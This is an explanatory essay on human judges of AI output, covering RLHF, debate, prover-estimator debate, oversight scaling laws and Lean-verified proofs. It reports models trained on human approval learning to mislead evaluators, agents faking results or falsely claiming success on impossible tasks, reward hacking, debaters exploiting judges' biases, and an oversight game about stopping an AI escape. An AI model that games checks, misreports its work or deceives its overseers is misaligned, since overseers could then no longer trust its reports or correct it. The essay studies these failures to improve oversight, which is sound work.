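In that study, people never saw the detectors' answers, and a formula combined those answers with their own. In most workplaces, a person sees the AI's suggestion and then decides. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The person made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the combinations studied.

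| Comparison | Difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

AI usually helped people, but an organisation would on average have done better using either the person or the AI alone, whichever was stronger. That baseline is slightly too demanding, because the higher of two measured scores in each experiment tends to include some good luck. Results varied enormously between experiments, and all of the AI systems predate mid-2023. Explaining the AI's answer or displaying its confidence made no significant difference.

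In one experiment, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. When the task was classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI again 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI in the wrong places. Detecting most AI-made media and text is more like the hotel review task, since many people perform near chance. A manager who looked only at the rise from 55 to 69 per cent would think the partnership was working, even though the AI was more accurate without the human reviewer.

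People may also misjudge how much agreement with an AI is worth. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) give the example of a disease that affects 1 in 1,000 patients. A doctor and an AI each detect 70 per cent of cases and wrongly flag 1 per cent of healthy patients. If only one of them has examined the patient and raises a flag, the chance of disease is 6.5 per cent. If both raise a flag based on independent evidence, the chance is 83.1 per cent. But if both relied on the same X-ray and made the same mistakes, the second flag would add nothing and the chance would still be 6.5 per cent. A doctor who mistook that flag for independent confirmation would put the chance at 83.1 per cent.

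Amin and colleagues call this error correlation neglect. In their model, a second opinion is worth what it adds to the evidence already available, minus the harm done by misusing it. When an AI signal overlaps enough with that evidence, showing it to people makes their decisions worse, even if the signal is informative. The model also predicts that if AI improves and people do not get better at using it, leaving the decision to the AI eventually becomes the best choice.

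Uncertainty about the AI's reliability is also a problem, even for someone who reasons perfectly. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) consider a person who knows their own reliability but not the AI's. If the person knew exactly how the AI's answers related to the truth, any new information in those answers would be useful. Without that knowledge, they can still be sure of benefiting if the AI is at least somewhat informative and its errors do not tend to go the same way as their own. If the errors do tend to go the same way, they can be sure of benefiting only if the AI is accurate enough, or they are inaccurate enough, to compensate.

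Byun and Wilder then compared human forecasts with those of GPT-5 models. Human and model errors had a correlation of 0.96 on a set of general forecasting questions and 0.22 on predictions of the results of social science experiments. Only one of the 12 combinations of task and prompt made the correlation negative, and the resulting gain was small.

Forecasting is a different task from spotting fakes, so these correlations may not carry over. But the same reasoning applies in reverse to a newsroom that has a good detector and is considering adding a human reviewer. Unless someone has measured how well that reviewer does on the latest fakes, the newsroom cannot be sure that adding them will help.

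People and AI can work well together when they make different errors. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 realistic written cases. Mixed groups of people and AI models did better than groups of either alone, because the people and the models made systematically different errors.

### What a weak judge can still add

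A weak judge adds less when the other check is stronger. If two judges make independent errors, combining their judgments in the best way gives a d′ equal to the square root of the sum of their squared d′ values. Adding the viewer with a d′ of 0.6 to a video detector with a d′ of 1.2 would give about 1.3, a modest gain. Adding the same viewer to a text detector with a d′ of 5 would give about 5.04.

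These figures assume that each judge is weighted correctly. If both judges count equally, the viewer and the text detector together have a d′ of only about 4.0, so adding the person makes the check worse. With equal weights and independent errors, a second judge helps only if their d′ is more than about 41 per cent of the first judge's.

A weak judge is worth keeping when their verdict could change what somebody does, when their errors differ from those of the other checks, and when whoever combines the answers knows roughly how reliable each one is. A weak judge is also more useful if the deceiver has only a few attempts.

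A judge who cannot meet these conditions by inspecting an item may still meet them by knowing something that the item does not contain. A mother who cannot tell a cloned voice from a real one may know that her daughter is on a plane. A detector that analyses the audio has no access to that fact, so the mother's judgement is still useful.

A viewer's verdict that is too weak to justify rejecting a picture can still help decide which pictures to check by a better method. Suppose a newsroom receives 1,000 pictures, of which 100 are fake, and has time to trace the origin of only 100. If it chose them at random, it would find about 10 fakes. If it chose them from the pictures that the viewer in the example had flagged, it would find about 16.

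Finally, someone who is unreliable about single items can estimate how common fakes are. If f is the share of items that the person flags, the share that are fake is:

p = (f − F) / (H − F)

If the viewer in the example flagged 36.6 per cent of a large sample, about 20 per cent of it would be fake. With 10,000 independent judgements, that estimate would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. But H and F have to come from a recent test with known answers, because a new generator can change both.

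## What scalable oversight asks of human judges

AI developers also depend on people who may be weak judges. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training language models, people rate or compare a model's answers. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. Developers then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. They also use human ratings to evaluate finished models.

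Raters know that the answers come from an AI, so they judge only whether the answers are correct. They can do this well when the work is easy, such as a summary of a page they have just read. It is harder when a model writes a long program or a scientific argument that an expert would need days to check. The worst cases are hard-to-supervise tasks, which *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) defines as tasks that lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Developers can have another AI do the rating, but *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) warns that machine ratings can be brittle or exploitable.

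### Training a model to win approval

A rater's mistake does more damage in training than in a single decision, because training reinforces whatever raters approve, including convincing errors. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect with human evaluators. The work is now dated, since it used models from 2023 with only about 7 billion parameters.

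In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run it and write their own tests. Evaluators saw answers from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which.

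For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on ratings of this task and one on general ratings of chatbots. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model on them. Instead, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers accepted, before and after | All verdicts that were wrong, before and after |
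|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of this task | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general ratings | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Training barely improved the correctness of the answers. In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than if they had tossed a coin.

The evaluators became worse at telling correct programs from incorrect ones, not just more lenient. Their approval rate rose by 14.3 percentage points and their error rate by 14.4. If the share of correct programs stayed about the same, almost all the extra approvals went to incorrect programs. Greater leniency alone would normally have increased approvals of correct programs too.

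The evaluators were still trying, as they spent slightly longer on each program after the model was trained and wrote slightly more tests. But the wrong programs had become harder to read, and some passed every test an evaluator wrote. In the reading task, the trained model argued more consistently for wrong answers and backed them with more convincing invented evidence. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models' wrong answers misled people far less often.

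More time might have helped, since three minutes is short for checking an answer against a long passage. But a developer who needs many thousands of ratings cannot have an expert spend hours on each one.

### What each proposal leaves to the human

Scalable oversight tries to reduce the judge's task to something a person can still do. The main proposals leave people with different tasks.

The simplest form of scalable oversight is to have an AI write critiques of another AI's work. Finding a fault in 5,000 lines of code may take a programmer days, while checking a claim that line 212 divides by zero may take a minute. The human must still be able to tell whether an alleged flaw is real, because someone who believes every critique will reject good work. A critic trained to convince people might also learn to invent plausible flaws, and the human may never hear about a flaw that the critic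 leaves out.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) points out that if a critique is hard to judge, another AI can criticise it. Debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, develops this idea. Two equally capable models argue for opposing answers, a judge picks the winner, and training rewards the winning model. The judge does not have to know the answer, but must find true arguments more persuasive than false ones. If the judge merely favours the better speaker, training will teach the models to speak well whether or not they are right.

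Judges who side with the truth only slightly more often than not could be good enough for training, because their random mistakes average out over thousands of debates. Their systematic mistakes do not, and a model can learn to exploit them. Such a small advantage for the truth would also not be enough for a single important decision.

Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling in the same year, as a way to build up the judge's abilities in stages. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes it as using models trained to predict human preferences to give feedback to other, more capable models. Suppose an AI designs a bridge. One assistant checks the loads, another the materials and a third the cost, and an engineer uses their reports to rate the whole design. People must first train each assistant by rating its work, so they have to judge every sub-task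 well. They must also judge whether the parts together make a safe bridge.

If an oversight design depends on 20 sub-tasks and people have an independent 95 per cent chance of judging each one correctly, they have only a 36 per cent chance of judging all 20 correctly. If the errors are not independent, it is hard to know how much the reports prove together, and Bowkis and colleagues think existing oversight methods may not solve this problem.

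Sandwiching, which Cotra proposed in 2021, tests oversight methods using a model whose ability lies between that of ordinary people and that of experts. Non-experts try to answer difficult questions with the model's help, and researchers score them against the experts' answers. To pass, the non-experts must do better than they would by accepting whatever the model tells them, so they have to recognise some of its mistakes without the knowledge that would make those mistakes obvious. The experts must also be right, so sandwiching works only on questions that somebody can already answer.

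### A debate about one piece of code

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example of how a debate can narrow a large question. One model has written a long and complex change to a piece of software, and another reviews it:

1. The coding model presents the change as correct.
2. The reviewing model objects that one function returns the wrong value for a particular input.
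3. The coding model works through the function line by line to show that the value is right.
4. The reviewing model disputes a single line, which calls a library (a collection of ready-made code). It says the library does not behave as the coding model claims.
5. The coding model cites the library's documentation.
6. The reviewing model replies that the company's live system runs a different version of the library from the one in the documentation.

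The human judge now only has to spend a minute looking up which version the live system runs, instead of reading the whole change.

The judge still relies on the reviewing model to pick the right point to dispute. If neither model mentions a worse fault in the change, the judge will not hear about it. Debate is supposed to prevent this by rewarding the reviewer for finding the most damaging flaw, but that works only if the reviewer can find it.

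### When nobody can find the flaw

In an obfuscated argument, both debaters may know that something is wrong, but neither can say where. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with prime numbers. Suppose a 600-digit number is the product of two large primes. A quick test can show that it is not prime without revealing its factors, and no known method can find them in a reasonable time.

A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, meaning that no whole number from 2 up to its square root divides it. It splits that range into ten parts and claims that none of them contains a factor. Nine of these claims are true. The honest debater knows that one must be false but has to guess which, so it has a 1 in 10 chance of being right. If the honest debater guesses correctly, its opponent splits that part into ten again. After three rounds, the honest debater has only a 1 in 1,000 chance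 of having guessed correctly every time.

Eventually the debate comes down to whether one number divides the original number. The judge does the division, correctly finds that it does not, and declares the dishonest debater the winner, which is the wrong verdict even though the judge made no mistake.

Here the judge could run the quick test, but an argument about medicine or economics may have no such shortcut. The problem also arises outside mathematics. In 2020, Barnes described how obfuscated arguments came up in practical experiments with debate.

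### The prover–estimator reply

One earlier solution required debaters to write out their full argument in a form a human could check. In the software example, the coding model would have to document every piece of the code in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. This gives up the main advantage of debate, which is that the judge and debaters can concentrate on a small part of the argument.

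In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' version, the prover still splits a claim into sub-claims, but the second debater, the estimator, only has to estimate how likely each one is to be true, not find the false one. The prover then picks a sub-claim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. They repeat the process with that sub-claim until they reach something a human can judge. If the prover named the right direction, it gains in proportion to the estimator's error, and otherwise it loses.

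In the prime-number debate, the estimator can remove the prover's incentive to hide a flaw. It rates the number as almost certainly not prime, but gives each of the ten parts a 90 per cent chance of containing no factor. The prover can gain much from these estimates only if it can locate the factor. If it picks a part at random, that part probably contains no factor, so the estimate of 90 per cent is off by only 10 points. If it splits the range again, the estimates rise to 99 per cent and the possible gain shrinks further. The prover also gets almost no credit for its original claim, because the estimator has rated that claim as very unlikely.

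The price is that some true arguments also lose. An estimator can express a little doubt about every step, and a delicate argument may not survive that. The method therefore guarantees success for an honest prover only if its argument is stable. Suppose each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if

probability that the conclusion is wrong ≤ ρ × ε

For example, suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two-thirds of them do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that ρ is then 4. If each study has at most a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the claim has at most a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. A proof with 20 steps that must all be correct has a ρ of 20, so with the same 5 per cent doubt about each step, the chance that its conclusion is wrong could be as high as 100 per cent. The prover then has to find a sturdier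 argument for the same conclusion, which may not exist.

These are mathematical results, and the July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier one. They also treat the human's answer to the final question as the truth, so although the method makes that question smaller, people still have to answer it correctly.

### Do true arguments persuade people more?

The best-known evidence for debate comes from Khan and colleagues, but it is now dated because the debaters were copies of GPT-4 Turbo. The questions were about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. After several weeks of practice, the judges gave 953 verdicts in the final test.

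| Help for the human judges | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| One AI adviser, arguing for the right answer half the time | 78% |
| Two AI debaters | 88% |

The debates helped judges become nearly as accurate as people in an earlier study, who answered 89 per cent of similar questions correctly when they could read the story themselves. Judges were at least 75 per cent confident on about two-thirds of the questions, and they were right on 94 per cent of those. They did no better when they could question the debaters.

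Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the models were, using an AI as the judge. The judge became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a single adviser was. A single adviser arguing for a wrong answer has no opponent to point out the error. Human judges might respond differently to persuasiveness, but they also did badly when a single adviser argued for the wrong answer.

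The judges in this experiment had help that real overseers may lack. Software marked every quotation that matched the story, and the judges were told to trust only those. Without these marks, a debater could have invented a different story in which its answer was right. Also, the debaters' advantage was that they had read the text, and a judge can benefit from a quotation without being able to follow a difficult argument.

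In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) removed the hidden text. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known facts about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. About half the human judges started with a false general belief about the topic. Each judge picked one of two statements, read a debate about them and picked again. Other people questioned a single adviser instead.

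| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The improvement after debate was statistically significant, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The debate group began below 50 per cent, so if the debates had only made people abandon their first answers and guess, accuracy would still have risen by almost 9 points. The final accuracy of 57.6 per cent is not clearly better than guessing either. Judging by the percentages, the debate group had about 90 people and the other about 80, so chance could also explain the 9-point gap between their final scores.

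Combining judges' votes helped more. When groups voted after reading the debates, with confident votes weighted more heavily, the share of groups that were right rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Discussing the debate with other judges added nothing.

Using a weaker AI as the judge is not a reliable alternative. In the same study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, but it did not significantly improve any of the other seven AI judges when they were not told to hold a particular belief. Carro and colleagues also describe two attempts in 2026 to train models through debate with AI judges. In one, debate reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the score is meant to measure. In the other, accuracy in mathematics improved, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

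### Judges who respond to style

People may also be swayed by features of an argument that are unrelated to its truth. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 369 people each judged an AI debate about who had committed the crime in a detective story. In most debates, one side used a style of argument intended to exploit a common bias. That side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect.

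The style moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used it, with an interval from 2.9 to 14.2. Only 30 per cent of judges could identify the side that used it, and those who could were less likely to choose that side.

Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the style changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so a typical attempt to exploit these biases might have less effect. But training similarly selects for arguments that win.

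The side accusing the culprit had little advantage to begin with. Judges agreed with it 63 per cent of the time when it spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second, an average of about 52 per cent. Speaking order may not explain that gap, because there were only four stories and the order in each never changed. The stories were also difficult, since the innocent suspect was the one readers most often suspected. Still, when judges are this close to chance, an effect of 8.6 points can decide which side usually wins.

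### When judges already know the AI's answer

In the debates above, judges did not know which answer the AI would have given if asked directly. Real overseers will often know this or be able to guess it. Recchia and colleagues therefore tested people who knew the AI's answer and knew that the AI was usually but not always right. The questions covered law, medicine or surgery, and the invented language Lojban. In both of their studies, the AI was right 75 per cent of the time, so someone who always accepted its answer would have scored 75 per cent.

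In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions before and after a conversation with the model. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, which is similar to a one-round debate. They were right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the other half, but they did not improve significantly more than the other half did. Overall, participants were right 71 per cent of the time, significantly less often than the model alone.

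Reading both arguments did help when the model was wrong, which is when oversight matters most, though the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance. A method can therefore help people catch an AI's mistakes without raising their overall score, if the AI makes few mistakes or people also reject more of its correct answers.

The second study gave people more time and better tools. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers judged the model's answers to 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research for each. Half of them also received a list of points to investigate, which the model had written to help them check its answer.

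| Group | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI answer and online research | 74% |
| The same, plus the AI's list of points to check | 73% |
| Online research only (10 people) | 73% |

The list did not help, possibly because experts thought only about 40 per cent of its points were likely to lead to useful research. The two best scores in the study, 90 and 88 per cent, came from people who had never seen the AI's answer. But that group had only ten people, and two others in it did very badly, so the result is a reason for further research and not yet evidence that people work better alone.

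More troublingly, people were more confident in the AI's answer after researching it than before, even when it was wrong. This also happened in the second wave of participants, who received $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains some true statements, and someone who checks those may be reassured. Some of the questions might also have misled anyone who researched them, whatever they believed beforehand.

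These results seem to conflict with the best-known sandwiching experiment, in which Bowman and colleagues found in 2022 that people talking to a model did better than either alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right than those who exchanged one or none. This suggests that many succeeded by giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepting the model's.

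That strategy works only while people know things that the model does not. Suppose a model knows 70 per cent of the answers, and a person knows half of the remaining 30 per cent and can tell when they know. Together they can reach 85 per cent without the person finding a flaw in the model's reasoning. If the next model knows 98 per cent, the person can add at most 2 points. This does not explain all of Bowman's results, because people also improved on questions about long texts, where they may have had other skills to contribute.

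### As the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, modelled how the chance of successful oversight depends on the gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees. They treat oversight as a game and give each player an Elo rating, the measure of skill that chess players use. If the overseer has a rating of G and the other system a rating of S, the overseer wins with probability

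p = 1 / (1 + 10^((S − G)/400))

These ratings measure skill in one game. In the model, once general ability is high enough to play at all, skill rises linearly with it until further ability makes no difference. The slope differs between games and between the two roles.

The model also covers oversight in stages, in which a trusted AI oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every stage has to succeed, so the overall chance is the product of the chances at each stage. Engels and colleagues estimated this overall chance for four games and a gap of 400 points in general ability, using the best number of stages for each game.

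| Game | The overseer's task | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the true side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden malicious function | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulation | 9.4% |

The chances fall further as the system being overseen gets stronger. All the players were AI models, so the figures do not measure how well people would do. Debate also looks safer than it is, because a judge who guessed at random would succeed half the time.

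## Where the comparison between media checks and AI oversight holds

The argument from undetectable output also applies to oversight if "fake" becomes "wrong but convincing":

1. Oversight works by having people inspect an AI's work and sort right from wrong.
2. Once wrong work is convincing enough, inspection gives them no usable cue.
3. Without a usable cue, training can make reviewers stricter but no better at telling right from wrong.
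4. So oversight stops protecting.

Provenance is much less useful for overseeing AI than for checking news pictures, because an overseer already knows that an AI did the work. A mathematician who uses a signature to confirm which model wrote a proof might learn how often that model's proofs fail, if somebody has measured it, but not whether this one does.

### What an overseer can do that a viewer cannot

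An AI developer controls the system it oversees, whereas someone who comes across a suspicious video has no power over whoever made it. The developer can question the model, require answers in a format that software can check, split a job into parts that are easier to judge, and retrain the model when reviewers find a fault. Premise 1, that oversight works by inspection, is false wherever one of these steps provides an outside check.

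A developer can also record what the model does while it works. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), nine AI agents each wrote 15 papers following up research by scientists at US national laboratories. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence. A reader with only the finished paper would have had no record to check it against.

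More control does not guarantee better judgement. Judges in the best-known debate experiment did no better when they could question the debaters. Retraining can also backfire, since training on human approval taught some models to mislead their evaluators.

### Proofs that few people can follow

Mathematics has the strongest outside check. A formal proof spells out every step according to the basic rules of logic, so a computer can verify it. Writing one used to take people years. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about packing spheres, took some 20 years of human work. In 2026, Anthropic's AI produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The proof is 13 million lines long and written in Lean, the most popular proof checker among mathematicians.

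In November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Anthropic's models had produced it as about 17 million lines of Lean code. Someone reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need more than a year and a half to finish. Yet volunteers certified the proof within about a day. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), it passed four checks:

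- Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent programs confirmed that the theorem in the code is exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, confirmed that the proof is valid.

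People needed to understand number theory only to check the statement, which is far shorter than the proof. *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (2026) divides the work in the same way. Its 1.9 million lines are too many for people to read, so they check the definitions and statements, and Lean checks the proof steps.

Using several checkers protects against a fault in any one of them. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, warns that bugs in Lean's core have allowed proofs of 0 = 1, and that a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit such flaws. But up to then, nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several results without one had been wrong. Three of these were among the 722 AI-written manuscripts that OpenAI published on 6 October 2026. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI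 withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company found errors in the three within 24 hours.

### Checking that the theorem says what it should

Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. The statement is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. But 0 is a natural number in Lean, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

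People would notice that mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A statement that is too easy to prove is more dangerous. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes an audit that found hundreds of defects in collections of Lean problems, including statements that are true only because nothing can meet their conditions. For example, "every even prime number above 2 is a perfect square" is true because no such primes exist. Lean would accept a proof of this statement, even though it doesn't apply to any actual number.

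The code may also prove less than the paper claims. Xena found that for around 38 of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed that Lean had confirmed the main result.

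How much people have to read depends on who wrote the definitions. The Riemann hypothesis was in a library that human experts had already checked. But an AI-written formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the building blocks of symmetry, relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most exotic of them. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof worked, since a wrong one would probably have broken it.

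A check is easier to trust if its standard existed before the work did and came from somebody else. For the same reason, calling a number saved in a phone years ago is easier to trust than clicking a "verification" link in the message being checked.

Even when a theorem is stated correctly in Lean, a valid Lean proof does not show that the accompanying written proof is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that an AI translating an argument into Lean can change the argument until Lean accepts it. They find a mismatch of this kind in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Readers can rely on the Lean version to know whether the theorem is true, but they still have to check the written argument if they want to learn from it.

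### When nobody understands the result

OpenAI's manuscripts included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate answers to many optimisation problems. When Aaronson (2026) wrote about it the next day in *The Mathocalypse*, the proof had a Lean certificate, but apparently nobody had understood it. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, found the manuscript impossible to read without AI help. She asked a model for the main claims about one part of the construction, and it had to gather them from all over the text.

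In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) describe the release as industrial pollution of mathematics. In their view, a theorem becomes credible only after people have read, criticised and absorbed its proof, and a flood of unreadable proofs uses up the attention this takes. This is a good reason not to treat certificates as a substitute for understanding. It is a weaker objection to using them as a check, because people can rely on a theorem without knowing why it is true, as engineers routinely do.

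The organisers of STOC 2027, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, have to decide which papers deserve attention. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* starts from the fact that AI lets people write papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee feared it would receive too many papers to discuss properly and that more of them would be mediocre. It also worried about talks by authors who could not answer basic questions about their own results.

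Authors may therefore submit no more than five papers, which are public and carry their names. Each paper also needs a video in which an author explains it. Reviewers may use AI to check correctness, but the committee expects them to evaluate the work themselves.

The video tests the author's understanding, which Lean cannot do. It is a poor test of correctness, because an author can clearly explain a proof that contains a subtle error. The two checks are therefore complementary. A committee member can also watch the video without first working through the paper.

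Even with the new rules, human attention is scarce. The STOC committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, up from about 800 in each of the previous two years. In November 2026, STOC listed 1,665. If three of the 99 committee members read each paper, each member would have about 50 to read.

### Errors that survive review

Most work has no equivalent of Lean, so people still have to inspect it. The main worry is then Premise 2, that convincing errors leave them no usable cue. In May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute made the strongest case that human checks can fail even if no AI is trying to deceive anyone.

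Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan to automate research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Each generation of AI agents helps people estimate how likely the next generation is to be scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden goal. If the estimate is low enough, developers deploy the next generation, which then helps assess its successor. They assume that the first agents are not scheming.

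Some of this research is easy to check, such as whether the code for an experiment works. But developers cannot safely test whether a powerful AI would do serious harm by giving it the chance. They have to use indirect evidence, such as honesty tests on the model or experiments on weaker models, and decide how much it proves. Experts can get such judgements wrong for a long time. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a medium that supposedly carried light, despite a lack of evidence.

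Human researchers make mistakes of this kind too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI mistakes to be harder to find. One reason is that training on human approval removes the errors reviewers catch and leaves the ones they miss. Suppose a model makes 100 errors. Eighty are of an obvious type that reviewers catch 90 per cent of the time, and 20 are of a subtle type that they catch 10 per cent of the time. If training removes exactly the errors they catch, the results are as follows:

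| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 80 | 8 |
| Subtle errors | 20 | 18 |
| Share of all errors that reviewers catch | 74% | 35% |
| Errors that get past reviewers | 26 | 17 |

The reviewers are as skilled as before, but their catch rate has halved. A developer who still trusted the old rate would expect about 7 of the remaining 26 errors to get through, but 17 actually would. A fraudster who discards unconvincing fakes causes a similar drop, although with the reviewers it can happen without anyone intending it.

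In this example, fewer errors get through than before, so selection alone does not make oversight worse in absolute terms. The danger is greater if training also teaches a model new ways to be convincingly wrong.

AI agents may also make what Bowkis and colleagues call alien mistakes, which people would not think to look for. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested. This mistake is easy to fix once somebody notices it, but a future safety argument might depend on concepts that no human reviewer can follow.

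So far, this is mostly a prediction. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many current errors are relatively easy to catch. They cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 per cent of samples. But the testers could easily recognise false success because they knew the tasks were impossible, an advantage that reviewers of new research do not have.

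### Ten papers and one assumption

Even if every piece of research is sound, people can combine the results badly. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a new model is scheming, and ten papers then report reassuring results, each twice as likely if the model is safe as if it is scheming. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose that all ten papers rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that this theory has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, the papers provide no evidence and the chance of scheming is still 50 per cent. The overall chance of scheming is then about 5 per cent, some 50 times as high as it seemed. A hundred more papers based on the same theory would barely reduce it.

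AI agents make this problem worse because copies of one model share the same training and tend to make the same mistakes. Agents can also produce so many papers that reviewers cannot trace all the shared assumptions. A reader checking a news story faces the same problem when one person generates ten websites, but can at least look for a newspaper with its own reporters. A developer whose agents all run on the same model may have no independent source to check against.

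In most sciences, experiments eventually expose errors. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research cannot count on this, because the first sign of a mistaken safety assessment could be a dangerous system that developers have already deployed. By contrast, a newspaper that publishes a fake picture can usually print a correction and learn from the mistake.

### Judges who had already done the work

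Some people notice signs of an error that others miss, as also happens with AI-written text. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI-written research to unusually well-prepared judges. They asked agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers, giving each agent six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as if for a top AI conference.

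They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments, but had made little progress on the questions themselves.

The authors knew enough not to be misled by this volume of work. One paper was about detecting when new data no longer resemble the data a model was built for. Its reviewer, Viet Nguyen, recognised that its contribution largely repeated earlier research. Nguyen also saw that after a few signals from inside the model failed, the agent wrongly concluded that no such signal could work. Both authors had worked on the same questions and could tell that the agents' first ideas were reasonable, because those ideas resembled their own early approaches. The agents went wrong later, when they abandoned those ideas after small, weak tests.

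Expert knowledge was most useful for deciding which faults mattered. An AI reviewer had noticed many of the same problems, including hand-picked examples and conclusions that went beyond the evidence. But it listed them alongside many minor complaints and usually recommended only a "weak reject". The agents responded by adding caveats when they should have started again.

Ordinary expert review is much less reliable than this. Kirgis and colleagues describe tests in which NeurIPS, a major AI conference, had two committees assess the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round.

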